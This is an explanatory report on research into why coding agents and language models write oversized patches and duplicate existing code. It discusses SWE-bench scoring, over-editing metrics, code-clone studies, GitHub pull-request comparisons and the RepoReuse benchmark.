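# Why code written by language models tends to be oversized and duplicative, and what that costs open-source reviewers

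## What is being reviewed, and what counts as unnecessary or duplicate code?

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, change and share. Anyone may also propose a set of edits, called a patch, but only the project's maintainers, many of them volunteers, can accept it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write patches with little human help. Many maintainers complain that these patches are too long because they alter lines unrelated to the problem or rebuild something the project already had. A patch can have one of these faults without the other.

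### Diffs, pull requests and review

Reviewers read a patch as a diff, a list of the lines it adds and removes. An edited line appears twice, once in its old form with a minus sign and once in its new form with a plus sign, so correcting a single word counts as two changed lines. On GitHub, the website where many open-source projects keep their code, a contributor submits the diff in a pull request (PR). According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, reviewers then comment on the diff line by line, automated checks run the project's tests, the contributor revises, and someone with permission merges the change into the project. A maintainer who doesn't want the change closes the request instead.

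Maintainers have to judge more than whether the code works. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written pull requests and pick a main reason whenever they wanted changes. The options were that the patch failed to fix the problem, that it broke other code, or that its code quality was poor, which covered verbose code and code that ignored the project's standards. Tests can catch many problems of the first two kinds, but maintainers mostly have to find verbosity and repetition by reading the code.

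### Coding agents and test-based scoring

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop until it submits a change. The model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, carries out the commands, supplies the instructions and sets limits on time or cost. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in mini-SWE-agent, which allows only shell commands, and in OpenCode, which has separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. An agent looks for existing code with the tools its harness offers, so any measurement of how much code it reuses reflects both the model and the harness.

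Researchers usually judge agents by running tests. The best-known benchmark of this kind, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), draws on about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. Its 2,294 tasks come from merged pull requests that resolved an issue (a bug report or a feature request) and changed the tests, and where at least one test that failed before the human fix passed after it.

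For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. The scorer applies the model's patch and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests check that the problem is fixed. The others, a median of 51 per task, check that existing behavior still works. A task counts as resolved if every test passes, and the resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved. The human fixes in the benchmark change 32.8 lines on average, but a three-line patch and a 300-line patch score the same if both pass. Tests that the model writes don't affect the score either, because the scorer resets the test files first.

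Passing a benchmark's tests is therefore a lower standard than being merged. Maintainers in METR's study reviewed patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people had checked for fairness, and would have rejected roughly half of them. That figure is already adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they also rejected about a third of the human-written patches that the projects had merged. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each, with no chance to respond to comments, so the result is better evidence of the gap between the two standards than of what current models can do.

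The tests also have faults. OpenAI stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives as one reason that the tasks had leaked into models' training data. OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after an audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the successor's tasks were broken. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned, and others checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. Tests that check too little also can't reliably show which lines of a patch are necessary.

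### Size, necessity and duplication

Take an invented example. A small calendar program has a function, `read_date`, which turns text such as "2026-03-05" or "5 March 2026" into a date. The part of the program that imports events from a file doesn't use it. It calls a stricter function from Python's standard library, and it crashes on "5 March 2026". A user reports the crash. The fix takes three changed lines:

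```diff
+from planner.dates import read_date

-    due = date.fromisoformat(row["due"])
+    due = read_date(row["due"])
```

Suppose a coding agent instead submits a patch that removes the same faulty line and adds forty lines. Twenty-seven of them form a new function, `parse_due_date`, which tries the common date formats one by one. One line calls that function. The other twelve, further down the file, skip any event whose date has passed and log a warning, which nobody had asked for. The project's tests pass with either patch.

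| | Three-line fix | Forty-line patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines added and removed | 3 | 41 |
| Separate blocks that the tests need | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Existing code written again | none | the date reader |

Size is the easiest of the three properties to measure and the least informative. It has to be judged against a baseline, usually the patch that a human developer wrote for the same issue, and a long patch may consist largely of tests or documentation that a maintainer wants. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) found that the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers had, but that most of the code it wrote was needed.

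A change is necessary if the task required it, and there are two workable ways to check this. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, deliberately broke working functions, so they knew in advance that the smallest repair was to undo the break. Anything a model changes beyond that is over-editing. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 inserted 60 lines to repair a one-line bug and passed the same five tests as the one-line repair. For real issues, where the smallest repair isn't known, Goel and colleagues split a finished patch into separate blocks of changed lines, revert each block in turn, and rerun the tests. If the tests now fail, the patch needed that block. They call the share of needed blocks the patch's necessity precision.

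The two methods disagree about the calendar patch. Nearly all of it is excess compared with the smallest repair. The removal test counts the second date parser as necessary, because the new line calls it and the program crashes without it. Only the twelve lines about past events count as unneeded, so the patch has a necessity precision of two thirds. Removal can identify superfluous parts, but it can't replace a part with a better one. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their standard is modest. A patch gets a perfect score if no single block can be removed, though it may still be far longer than the shortest patch that would work. Finding the shortest patch requires searching through combinations of edits, and the number of combinations grows exponentially.

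The removal method can also mistake necessary code for excess when the tests are incomplete. If the issue mentions an odd date format that no test covers, the block that handles it will look unnecessary. Goel and colleagues therefore treat the share of unneeded blocks as an upper limit on the true excess, and they grade the human developers' patches the same way for comparison.

Duplication is a relation between the patch and the rest of the project, so neither a line count nor a test run reveals it. Ma and colleagues describe it as a choice between calling an existing function and writing its logic again. The tests pass either way. In their experiments, duplicated logic had appeared in 50.8% of the task sequences by the fifth task. In the calendar patch, the second parser is a duplicate, while the lines about past events are unnecessary but repeat nothing. If the project had not already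 contained `read_date`, the same twenty-seven lines would still have been long, but they would have been necessary and original.

### Code clones

Software engineers call a piece of code that repeats another a code clone, and they sort clones into four types. The definitions in *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (2020) are the usual ones. Type 1 is an exact copy, apart from spacing, layout and comments. Type 2 also allows different names and constants. In type 3 somebody has added, removed or altered whole statements. Type 4, the semantic clone, is different text that does the same or a similar job. Here is a two-line function:

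```python
def is_weekend(day):
    return day.weekday() >= 5
```

A type 1 clone of it has the same two lines, perhaps with a comment:

```python
def is_weekend(day):
    return day.weekday() >= 5   # Monday is 0
```

A type 4 clone shares almost no text with it:

```python
def on_rest_day(d):
    return d.strftime("%a") in ("Sat", "Sun")
```

The first two types are precisely defined, but researchers disagree about how much text a type 3 pair must share and how closely the behaviour of a type 4 pair must match. The functions above give the same answers when the program uses English names for the days. If it uses French names, the last function never detects a weekend, so whether the functions still count as clones is a matter of judgment.

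The calendar program's second parser is a type 4 clone of `read_date`. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) expect this type in particular from language models, because a model writes the function afresh. A person who duplicates code tends to copy and paste it instead, which leaves type 1 or type 2 clones. If they are right, models' clones are the hardest to detect with existing tools, which mostly compare text or structure.

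The usual remedy for clones is refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. A programmer moves the repeated logic into one function and replaces every copy with a call to it. In the calendar patch, that function already exists, so the programmer can delete `parse_due_date` and call `read_date` instead.

### Why clones matter, and when they don't

The main argument against clones is that a later fix to one copy can miss the others. Suppose `read_date` reads "5/3/26" as a day in the year 26 instead of 2026. A maintainer corrects it and closes the bug report without knowing about the second parser, which continues to give imported events the wrong year.

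In *Do Code Clones Matter?* (2009), Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues tried to count such cases in five programs in daily use, each between 197,000 and 495,000 lines long: three written in C# for the reinsurer Munich Re, an old Cobol system at a German life insurer, and Sysiphus, an open-source collaboration tool written in Java. Their detector searched for passages of at least ten statements that matched when names and constants were ignored, and allowed up to five edits between copies. For Cobol, which is wordier, they doubled both limits. They removed false matches by hand, then showed the groups whose copies differed to the programs' developers, who said whether each difference was deliberate and, if not, whether it was a fault. For the Cobol system, the developers judged only a sample.

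The detector found 1,427 groups of clones, and in 724 of them, about half, the copies had diverged. The developers called the difference unintentional in 203 groups, and 107 of those, again about half, contained a fault. Seventeen of the faults could crash the program or lose data. In one pair, for example, only one copy checked for a missing value before using it. Another 44 caused wrong behaviour that users could see, and the remaining 46 had effects that users could not see. The researchers counted doubtful cases as deliberate and harmless, so 107 is a conservative figure.

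In the Cobol system, only 10% of the differences between copies were accidental, against 29 to 37% in the other four programs. Cautious judging explains some of that gap, since the original developers were no longer available. But its maintainers also told the researchers that copying was so common in Cobol that they routinely searched for duplicates. Copies that everybody knows about therefore seem to do much less damage, and a duplicate parser added unnoticed with a bug fix is close to the worst case.

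It is uncertain how far these numbers apply to model-written code. The detector matched text, so the study did not cover type 4 clones. The mechanism should be the same for them, and a copy that a text search can't find is presumably easier to forget, but the study gives no rate for them. It also doesn't establish that cloned code is buggier than other code. The study had no fault counts for the rest of the five programs, so its results had to be compared with a published range of 0.1 to 50 faults per thousand lines, which is too wide to settle much.

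Other researchers have found less harm. Wagner, Abdulkhaleq and colleagues (2016), in *On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults*, traced recorded bugs through three Java systems at a German engineering firm. Of the type 3 clones, 17% contained a fault, but the developers had changed most of the copies together and had fixed half of the faults in every copy. The paper also reviews earlier studies with similar findings. Rahman, Bird and Devanbu found that most bugs in four open-source projects had no significant connection with clones, and Bettenburg and colleagues judged that only 1 to 4% of inconsistent changes to clones introduced a fault. The results differ partly because the studies counted different things. Juergens's team counted groups of copies that contained a fault, whether or not anyone had ever run into it, while Bettenburg's counted individual changes. Even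 so, it is too strong to say that clones cause bugs in general, though some bugs do come from clones that people lose track of.

There is also a case for leaving duplicates alone, because merging two similar pieces of code means deciding what they have in common, and with only two examples that guess is often wrong. Suppose the calendar program had two separate date readers, one for a form that people fill in and one for imported files, and a contributor merged them. If the form later has to accept "next Friday" while the importer must reject anything ambiguous, the shared function needs an option for each requirement, and every change to it risks breaking both callers. Two separate copies would have been easier to maintain. The programmers' rule of three, which Martin Fowler popularised in his book *Refactoring*, is therefore to tolerate the second copy and extract a shared function when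 the third appears.

That defence barely applies to the forty-line patch. The shared function already exists and handles the format in the bug report, so there is no abstraction to get wrong, and reusing it takes one import. Separate code would be easier to defend if `read_date` guessed at ambiguous dates and the importer had to refuse them. A maintainer can't tell from the diff whether it does, because the patch doesn't touch the file that contains `read_date`.

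## Are model-written patches larger than they need to be?

Model-written patches are often larger than necessary when they make small repairs to a single function, sometimes by dozens of lines. In patches to whole projects, most of the extra code is tests, and whether coding agents leave more unnecessary code than human developers depends on the method used to check. Comparisons of actual pull requests on GitHub have produced conflicting results, probably in large part because the researchers chose their comparison groups differently.

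### Repairing a single function

Zhu and colleagues put one or two bugs into the working solutions to 400 Python problems from BigCodeBench, a public collection of programming tasks with solutions and tests. For example, they turned `<` into `<=`, shifted a list index by one or swapped `max` for `min`. They kept a broken version only if it failed the problem's tests. The functions average about ten lines. Half of them can be repaired by changing one token (a name, number, operator or punctuation mark), and no repair changes more than two lines.

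Each model received the problem statement, the broken function and the request "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." Scoring an answer involves three versions of the function: the broken code C, the original working code G and the model's repair M. The distance d between two versions is the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the token count of the longer one. The excess edit distance is then

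```
excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)
```

The first term is the size of the model's edit, and the second is the size of the known repair. If one token in a 100-token function is wrong, the known repair replaces that token, so its distance is 1/100, or 0.01. If a model makes the same repair and adds 60 tokens of input checks, it makes 61 edits and its version is 160 tokens long, so its distance is 61/160, or about 0.38. The excess is about 0.37. Comments and layout don't affect the score. The averages cover only repairs that passed the tests, so a model can't lower its average by leaving the code unchanged.

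Zhu and colleagues gave 20 models the same function to repair, five times each. The bug was an off-by-one error. GPT-5.4 inserted 60 lines, which not only corrected the error but also checked the inputs, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve. Among the models that passed the tests every time, the median repair ranged from 2 to 60 inserted lines, so the function didn't require a long patch.

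Over the whole benchmark the average excess was 0.195, with a wide spread between models. These are some of the results with reasoning switched on, meaning that the model works through the problem in text before it answers:

| Model | Functions repaired | Average excess edit distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.2% | 0.060 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 0.097 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.145 |
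| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.299 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.395 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.438 |

The models that edited most also repaired the fewest functions, so the additional code doesn't seem to have improved correctness. Newer models did not consistently edit less. With reasoning off or at its minimum, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.310, GPT-5 scored 0.397 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.299. Anthropic's Sonnet models did improve, from 0.278 for version 3.5 to 0.101 for version 4.6. All of these models now have successors.

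The behaviour is also more uneven than an average shows. In a larger run, five models produced 8,195 passing repairs. About a third changed no more than the known repair did, while 530 had an excess of at least 0.5, meaning the model had rewritten most of the function or added a large amount of new code to it. GPT-5.5 sorted those 530 into categories that could overlap. In 64%, the model had added broad input checks or fallbacks, and in 63% it had solved the task from scratch when it could have patched the existing solution. About a quarter had new features, such as extra lines and legends on a plot.

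The most troubling category for a maintainer is probably the 35% in which the model changed what the function returns or does. One function recorded measurements as separate lines in a file. GPT-5.5 fixed its bugs but also made it write a single JSON array. The tests still passed, although the new format would break any program that reads the file line by line.

The score mostly matches programmers' judgement of which edits are oversized. Three developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which model had written each one. Where a majority had a preference, they found the repair with the lower excess easier to review in 95% of cases and more faithful to the original in 97%. One person then audited 100 repairs with a high excess. Of these, 79 contained plainly unnecessary edits, 17 were reasonable fixes of a different kind, and 4 were unclear, so the score sometimes penalises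 a good alternative. The samples are small, and the three developers were acquaintances of the researchers.

I would be more careful about generalizing this result. The request to "fix and complete" a function somewhat encourages additions, and asking the models to keep the original code reduced the excess but didn't eliminate it. Most programmers would presumably change only the one wrong token, but nobody tested them on the same broken functions.

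### Patches to whole projects

Goel and colleagues applied their removal test to 7,660 patches that had already passed their benchmark's tests. Eighteen models had written them using GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. Of these patches, 6,728 were for SWE-bench Verified and 932 were for DeepSWE, a newer benchmark of 113 long tasks in five programming languages.

The analysis first replays the agent's recorded edits on the original code to find when the agent wrote each line. A program then splits the patch into blocks, which are runs of changed lines in one file. Two runs count as one block if only one unchanged line separates them, and a new file is one block whatever its length. The program labels each block as code, tests, documentation, configuration, or comments and formatting. It then reverts the blocks one at a time and reruns the benchmark's tests to see which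 blocks the patch needs to pass.

Because the benchmark resets the test files before scoring, removing an agent's tests can't make the patch fail. Goel and colleagues therefore count every edit to a test file as an extra edit, along with any other block that the patch didn't need. The extra edits may therefore include some that maintainers would want.

The headline figure, that the median model on SWE-bench Verified changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, appears to count the models' tests but not the developers'. The benchmark stores the developers' tests separately, and every task in it comes from a pull request that changed tests. Outside test files, the ratio is 1.09. For code alone it is 0.86, so the median model changed somewhat fewer lines of code than the developers did. The code-only ratio ranges from 0.72 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 1.36 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini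 3.6 Flash.

On DeepSWE the extra edits are of a different kind:

| | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests, as a share of extra edits | 61% | 26% |
| Code | 21% | 58% |
| Documentation | 13% | 12% |
| Necessity precision of agents' code | 0.887 | 0.797 |
| Necessity precision of developers' code | 0.864 | 0.785 |

Most SWE-bench tasks are bug fixes, while DeepSWE tasks require whole features, and DeepSWE patches contain about six times as many blocks. A model building a feature has many more chances to add an option or a check that nobody requested. On DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks also tended to leave more unneeded code, but this pattern did not appear on SWE-bench Verified.

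Goel and colleagues measured how well the tests that agents add catch bugs by planting 1,962 small artificial ones in the agents' code. The agents' tests caught 68%, compared with 46% for the project's existing tests in the same files and 77% for the benchmark's tests. They also caught about a fifth of the bugs that the benchmark's tests missed. Maintainers may well welcome such tests, but someone still has to read them, and some exist only because of unneeded code. In patches that contained both new tests and unneeded code, 38% of the test blocks referred to something that existed only in the unneeded part.

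An average necessity score of 0.887 for code means that about 11% of the code blocks in the average agent patch on SWE-bench Verified were unneeded. But a patch with a single code block always scores 1, because removing that block brings the bug back, and half of the developers' patches have only one. When the blocks from all patches are pooled, roughly 26% of the agents' blocks and 33% of the developers' were unneeded. Among patches with at least two code blocks, agents average about 0.75 and developers 0.73. Agents do slightly better than developers on both measures, but the share of removable code in these larger patches is well above 11%.

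Models also differ more than the averages show. Eleven of the 18 scored significantly better than the developers on SWE-bench Verified. Three, all Gemini Flash models from Google, scored significantly worse. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of the tasks, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded blocks of code per task and Flash left 1.23.

### A stricter check reverses the comparison with developers

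A third of the developers' own code blocks were not needed to pass the benchmark's tests. Some of those blocks probably served no purpose, but others may have handled cases that no test covers.

Goel and colleagues therefore rechecked the blocks that the tests had marked as unneeded. For each block, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote short scripts that call the changed code and print the results. The researchers ran those scripts on the agent's full patch, on the same patch without the block, and on the developers' version of the project. They reclassified the block as needed if removing it changed the output and the developers' version gave the same output as the full patch. In those cases, the block produced behavior that the developers had also implemented but the tests didn't cover.

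Of the 3,559 agent blocks they examined this way, 36% turned out to be needed. Another 45% changed the program's behaviour in ways the developers had not, 11% had no effect that the scripts could detect, and the rest were mixed or matched neither version. Among the developers' supposedly unneeded blocks, 84% turned out to be needed. After these corrections, the agents went from leading the developers by 2.3 percentage points to trailing them by 4.5. Twelve of the 18 models now scored significantly worse than the developers, and none scored better.

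| A block counts as needed if removing it... | Agents | Developers | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| makes a test fail | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 |
| makes a test fail, or removes behaviour that the developers' version also has | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 |
| makes a test fail, or changes behaviour in any way | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 |

The middle row favours developers because their version is the standard. Any block of theirs that has any effect agrees with it, so their score is the same in the last two rows. An agent loses points whenever it makes a different choice, even a sensible one. The first row has the opposite weakness, because it gives no credit for handling a case that the issue describes but the tests omit. The last row would accept almost any code, including the twelve lines in the calendar patch that skip past events.

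So the claim that agents write leaner code than developers doesn't hold, and the opposite claim isn't well established either. People would have to judge the blocks to settle the question. Goel and colleagues prepared a sample of 80 for this but left the labelling to future work. The 45% finding is more solid. It comes to 1,586 blocks, or about one for every four patches, and each adds behaviour that the developers' fix doesn't have. A reviewer can't skim past such a block as harmless padding, because the issue may not have asked for the behaviour it adds.

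All three researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, so the main harness they studied, Copilot CLI, is their own company's product. They also compared it with two others, using tasks that the same model had solved in both Copilot CLI and the other harness. The necessity precision of three models in Anthropic's Claude Code differed from the Copilot CLI figures by at most 0.016, and six OpenAI models in Codex CLI matched about as closely on DeepSWE. The results therefore don't appear to be peculiar to Copilot CLI, although the same team ran these comparisons. All of the patches had passed their tests, and failed attempts may contain more unnecessary code.

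### How both results can be true

Zhu and colleagues found widespread over-editing, while Goel and colleagues found that most of the code agents write is necessary. These findings conflict less than they seem to because the studies measured different kinds of waste.

The removal test can't detect that a needed block is far longer than it has to be, as with the second date parser in the calendar patch. If GPT-5.4's 60-line repair had been one unbroken block in a SWE-bench patch, it would have scored a perfect necessity precision of 1 despite a very large excess edit distance.

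The baselines also differ. On the function benchmark, a model's patch is compared with the smallest repair known to work, while on SWE-bench an agent's patch is compared with the developer's fix. Developers don't write minimal patches either. Their fixes average about 33 lines, so a few surplus lines make little difference to the ratio, but they increase it greatly when the correct repair is a single token.

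Other differences between the studies could matter, though neither study isolates them. The models in the function benchmark replied with a rewritten function, which makes it easy to make extra changes, while an agent usually edits a file by replacing a particular passage. No model appears in both sets of main results, and the agents used mostly newer ones. SWE-bench Verified has also leaked into training data, so a model may partly recall the developers' fix and write a more focused patch than it would for an unfamiliar bug.

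### Pull requests on GitHub

Every model in a benchmark gets the same tasks, but on GitHub a person decides what to ask an agent for, whether to edit the result and whether to submit it. A comparison of agent and human pull requests therefore measures those decisions as well as how agents write code. Which human pull requests are chosen for the comparison can also determine the result.

Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, controlled for this most closely. They searched for pull requests that contained the phrase "Generated with Claude Code", which Anthropic's agent adds to its descriptions, and found matches for 567 of them: pull requests that the same people had made to the same projects without the agent. The agent's pull requests came from its first two months, February to April 2025. These are the medians for the first version that each contributor submitted:

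| | With Claude Code | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines added | 48 | 24 |
| Lines deleted | 7 | 8 |
| Files changed | 2 | 2 |
| Words in the description | 355 | 56 |

The pull requests written with the agent added twice as many lines but deleted about the same number and touched no more files. Their descriptions were about six times as long. Watanabe and colleagues report only the difference in description length as statistically significant, so the doubling of added lines is suggestive at best. The longer descriptions give maintainers more to read before they reach the code, but they may also help if they explain the change accurately.

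The same researchers sorted a sample of the merged pull requests by purpose and found that 40% of those written with the agent had more than one, compared with 12% of the others. The three most common combinations were a feature with tests, a refactoring with tests and a bug fix with tests. Many projects expect tests with such changes, so a patch with more than one purpose is not necessarily the unfocused kind that maintainers complain about. As on SWE-bench Verified, the agents' contributions look bigger and broader in good part because they come with tests.

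A much larger comparison, *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026), found the opposite. It examined 24,014 merged pull requests by five coding agents and 5,081 by people, and the human ones were larger on every measure. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that neither group tends to be larger, the gap was 0.28 for lines added, which is small, and about 0.45 for both lines deleted and files changed, which is moderate. Changes by Copilot, Cursor and Devin were consistently small, while those by Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex varied more in size.

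Ogenrwot and Businge don't describe matching the two groups by project or author, and a lack of matching could produce the result by itself. If people give agents small chores and write large features themselves, the agents' pull requests will be smaller on average, even if an agent would write a longer patch than a person for any given chore. The study's method of counting lines may add to the gap. It sums the changes over all the commits (saved steps of the work) in a pull request, so a line that the contributor writes and later rewrites counts more than once, although a reviewer who opens the finished diff sees only the final version.

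Their figures for commits are also puzzling. They report that human pull requests tend to have more commits, but their totals average about 18 per agent pull request and fewer than 5 per human one. Both can be true only if the typical agent pull request is small, as they say, but a minority contain a very large number of commits.

In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) report results that fall in between. They compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, drawn from the same Python projects and periods, on six characteristics, including changed files and changed lines. They found several differences but judged most too small to matter much in practice. The sampling removes the differences between projects that may have distorted the larger study, but it doesn't ensure that the agents and the people were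 doing the same kind of work.

A fourth study looked at files instead of pull requests. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 19,816 files whose comments credited a tool such as ChatGPT against 36,467 human-written files from the same projects. The AI-generated files averaged 171 lines of code, against 132 for the human-written ones, and their functions averaged 122 tokens, against 95. Comments made up 18% of both groups, so they don't account for the difference. But the researchers had tried to pick human-written files of similar length, which makes the gap between files hard to interpret. The difference in average function length is tiny relative to how much the functions varied. The sample also includes only files that somebody chose to label as AI-generated, and a long file can grow out of many small patches.

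All four samples end in 2025, so none of them covers the models that agents use now. The two largest comparisons of pull requests also include only merged ones, so they leave out any that maintainers closed for being too long or that contributors split up when asked. Merged pull requests from agents and people may therefore be similar in size even if the submitted ones are not.

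## Do models rewrite code that already exists?

Coding agents often rewrite functions that a project already has, at least in experiments that look for this behaviour. On a benchmark whose tasks all build on existing code, the best agent left about a quarter of the relevant library functions unused. By the fifth task in a row, about half of all runs contained a rewritten function. The evidence from actual pull requests is weaker. In one project, agents' contributions scored almost twice as high as people's on a measure of similarity to existing code, but that may be because the agents added more functions.

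### How RepoReuse decides what an agent should reuse

Researchers can tell that an agent overlooked a useful function only if they already know which functions were useful. Ma and colleagues therefore chose the functions first and wrote tasks to fit them. Their benchmark, RepoReuse, has 75 chains of five tasks each and uses five established Python libraries, including the plotting library seaborn.

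A program maps which functions in a library call which others. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol starts at one of the library's internal functions, follows the map from call to call, and collects a few functions that could plausibly serve one purpose. It writes a task description that never names those functions, a reference solution that calls them, and about eleven test cases. The expected answers come from running the reference solution. Automatic checks reject a task if an empty answer passes the tests or if the reference solution doesn't actually call the chosen functions. After the first task in a chain, the reference solution calls an average of 1.9 library functions and 2.4 functions from earlier tasks.

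The agent receives the description and a copy of the library without its tests or version history, either of which could give the answer away. It has to put its code in one new file and may not edit existing files. Each task begins a new session, but the files the agent wrote for earlier tasks stay in place. The description lists the functions in those files, explains each one, and encourages the agent to use them. The agent has to find the library's own functions itself, although its instructions tell it to look for existing modules and reuse them where that makes sense.

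The main score is the reuse rate:

```
reuse rate = listed functions that the agent's code calls / listed functions
```

The list contains the functions the reference solution calls. Ma and colleagues calculate one reuse rate for the project's functions and another for functions the agent wrote earlier. Suppose the reference solution to a new task in the calendar program calls `read_date` and `is_weekend`, which the program already has, and three functions the agent wrote for previous tasks. If the agent's code calls `is_weekend` and two of those three, the agent's reuse rate is 1/2 for the project's functions and 2/3 for its own.

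Ma and colleagues count a reimplementation when an agent's new code skips an existing function but calls at least 80% of the functions inside it. Skipping the function isn't enough on its own, because the agent may have solved the problem another way. They apply the test only to functions that call at least three others, not counting Python's built-in ones. For example, if `read_date` calls five helper functions, new code that skips `read_date` is a reimplementation if it calls at least four of those helpers.

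The duplicated-chain rate then measures how far these copies have spread:

```
duplicated-chain rate after task t =
    chains with a reimplementation in any of tasks 1 to t / all chains
```

In a set of four chains, one might have its first reimplementation in task 1, another in task 3, and the other two none at all. The rate would then be 25% after tasks 1 and 2, and 50% from task 3 onwards. It can never fall, because every chain carries its earlier files forward.

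### What the agents reused

Ma and colleagues ran four models in each of two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, which makes 3,000 attempted tasks in all.

| Model and harness | Library functions reused | Own functions reused | Duplicated chains after task 5 | Resolve rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, OpenCode | 75.7% | 86.4% | 25.3% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, mini-SWE-agent | 68.8% | 84.2% | 33.3% | 66.4% |
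| GPT-5.6 Terra, mini-SWE-agent | 62.8% | 71.1% | 60.0% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenCode | 61.6% | 67.0% | 52.0% | 44.5% |
| GLM-5.3, OpenCode | 56.1% | 73.7% | 50.7% | 44.3% |
| GLM-5.3, mini-SWE-agent | 55.3% | 71.7% | 58.7% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3.7-plus, OpenCode | 50.5% | 67.8% | 69.3% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3.7-plus, mini-SWE-agent | 48.9% | 67.7% | 57.3% | 27.7% |

Even the best combination of model and harness missed 24.3% of the library functions and 13.6% of its own earlier functions. The second figure is more surprising because the task description had listed and recommended those functions. The model mattered more than the harness. Switching harness changed a model's reuse of library functions by at most seven percentage points, while the best and worst models were 20 points apart in one harness and 25 in the other.

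Averaged over the eight combinations, the duplicated-chain rate rose from 13.8% after the first task to 50.8% after the fifth. Ma and colleagues report that pass rates barely changed over the same tasks, but they don't give figures for individual tasks. A constant risk per task would produce about the same rise in duplication, so the rise need not mean that the models got worse. If every task carried an independent 13.8% risk of a first reimplementation, 52% of chains would contain one by the fifth task (1 − 0.862⁵).

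There is better evidence that the agents got worse at reusing their own code. The reuse rate fell from 83.9% in the second task to 69.1% in the fifth, and it fell in all eight combinations, even though the agents almost always opened the earlier code before writing more. Their reuse of library functions fell only from about 65% in the first task to about 61% in the last.

In the fourth task of one seaborn chain, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash wrote a function that splits a column of numbers into groups and subtracts each group's average. The fifth task asked for summaries, by category, of values centred this way. The agent read its earlier function in full, then wrote the same conversion, grouping and centring steps again in a 262-line file. The reference solution needed only 68 lines because it called the earlier function and summarised the output. The agent's version passed all ten tests.

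The agent's choice was understandable, because the earlier function returns rows of plain values, which are awkward to calculate with. A programmer might have split that function in two so that both tasks could share the centring code, but the benchmark doesn't allow changes to existing files.

### Limits of a single reference solution

The reuse rate is measured against one solution, though most programming tasks have several good ones. An agent gets no credit for calling a different function that does the job equally well, or for calling a public function that uses the listed one internally, since only direct calls count. Many maintainers would prefer the public function, because the listed functions lie beneath the library's public interface and may change without notice. So the 24.3% probably includes some decisions that a reviewer would accept.

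The test for reimplementation misses cases where an agent rewrites a function along with its helpers, or rewrites a small function with fewer than three calls. It can also produce false positives, because two functions can call the same helpers for different purposes.

Unfinished attempts also lower measured reuse, because Ma and colleagues still score a task when an agent runs out of time and leaves no file. The models with the lowest resolve rates also reuse library functions the least, which may partly reflect unfinished work. Rewriting library functions may also cause failures, because the tasks depend on conventions in the library's code that its documentation doesn't explain. Four models are too few to separate these explanations.

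People did not attempt the tasks, so there is no human reuse rate to compare against. A newcomer to seaborn might well miss a quarter of its relevant internal functions, but would be less likely to forget a function they had written an hour earlier.

Ma and colleagues also tested a narrow selection of models. They included none from Anthropic or Google, so they have no results for Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. From OpenAI they tested GPT-5.6 Terra but not the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The four models they tested differed so much that the results for one of them are a poor guide to any of these untested models.

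RepoReuse also covers only duplication inside a library, but models sometimes copy code from other software that a project depends on. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes a patch for Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. The model copied more than 100 lines into Sphinx from Docutils, a separate library that Sphinx already calls. The developers' own fix kept calling Docutils and intercepted one step of its work.

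### Agents extending their own programs

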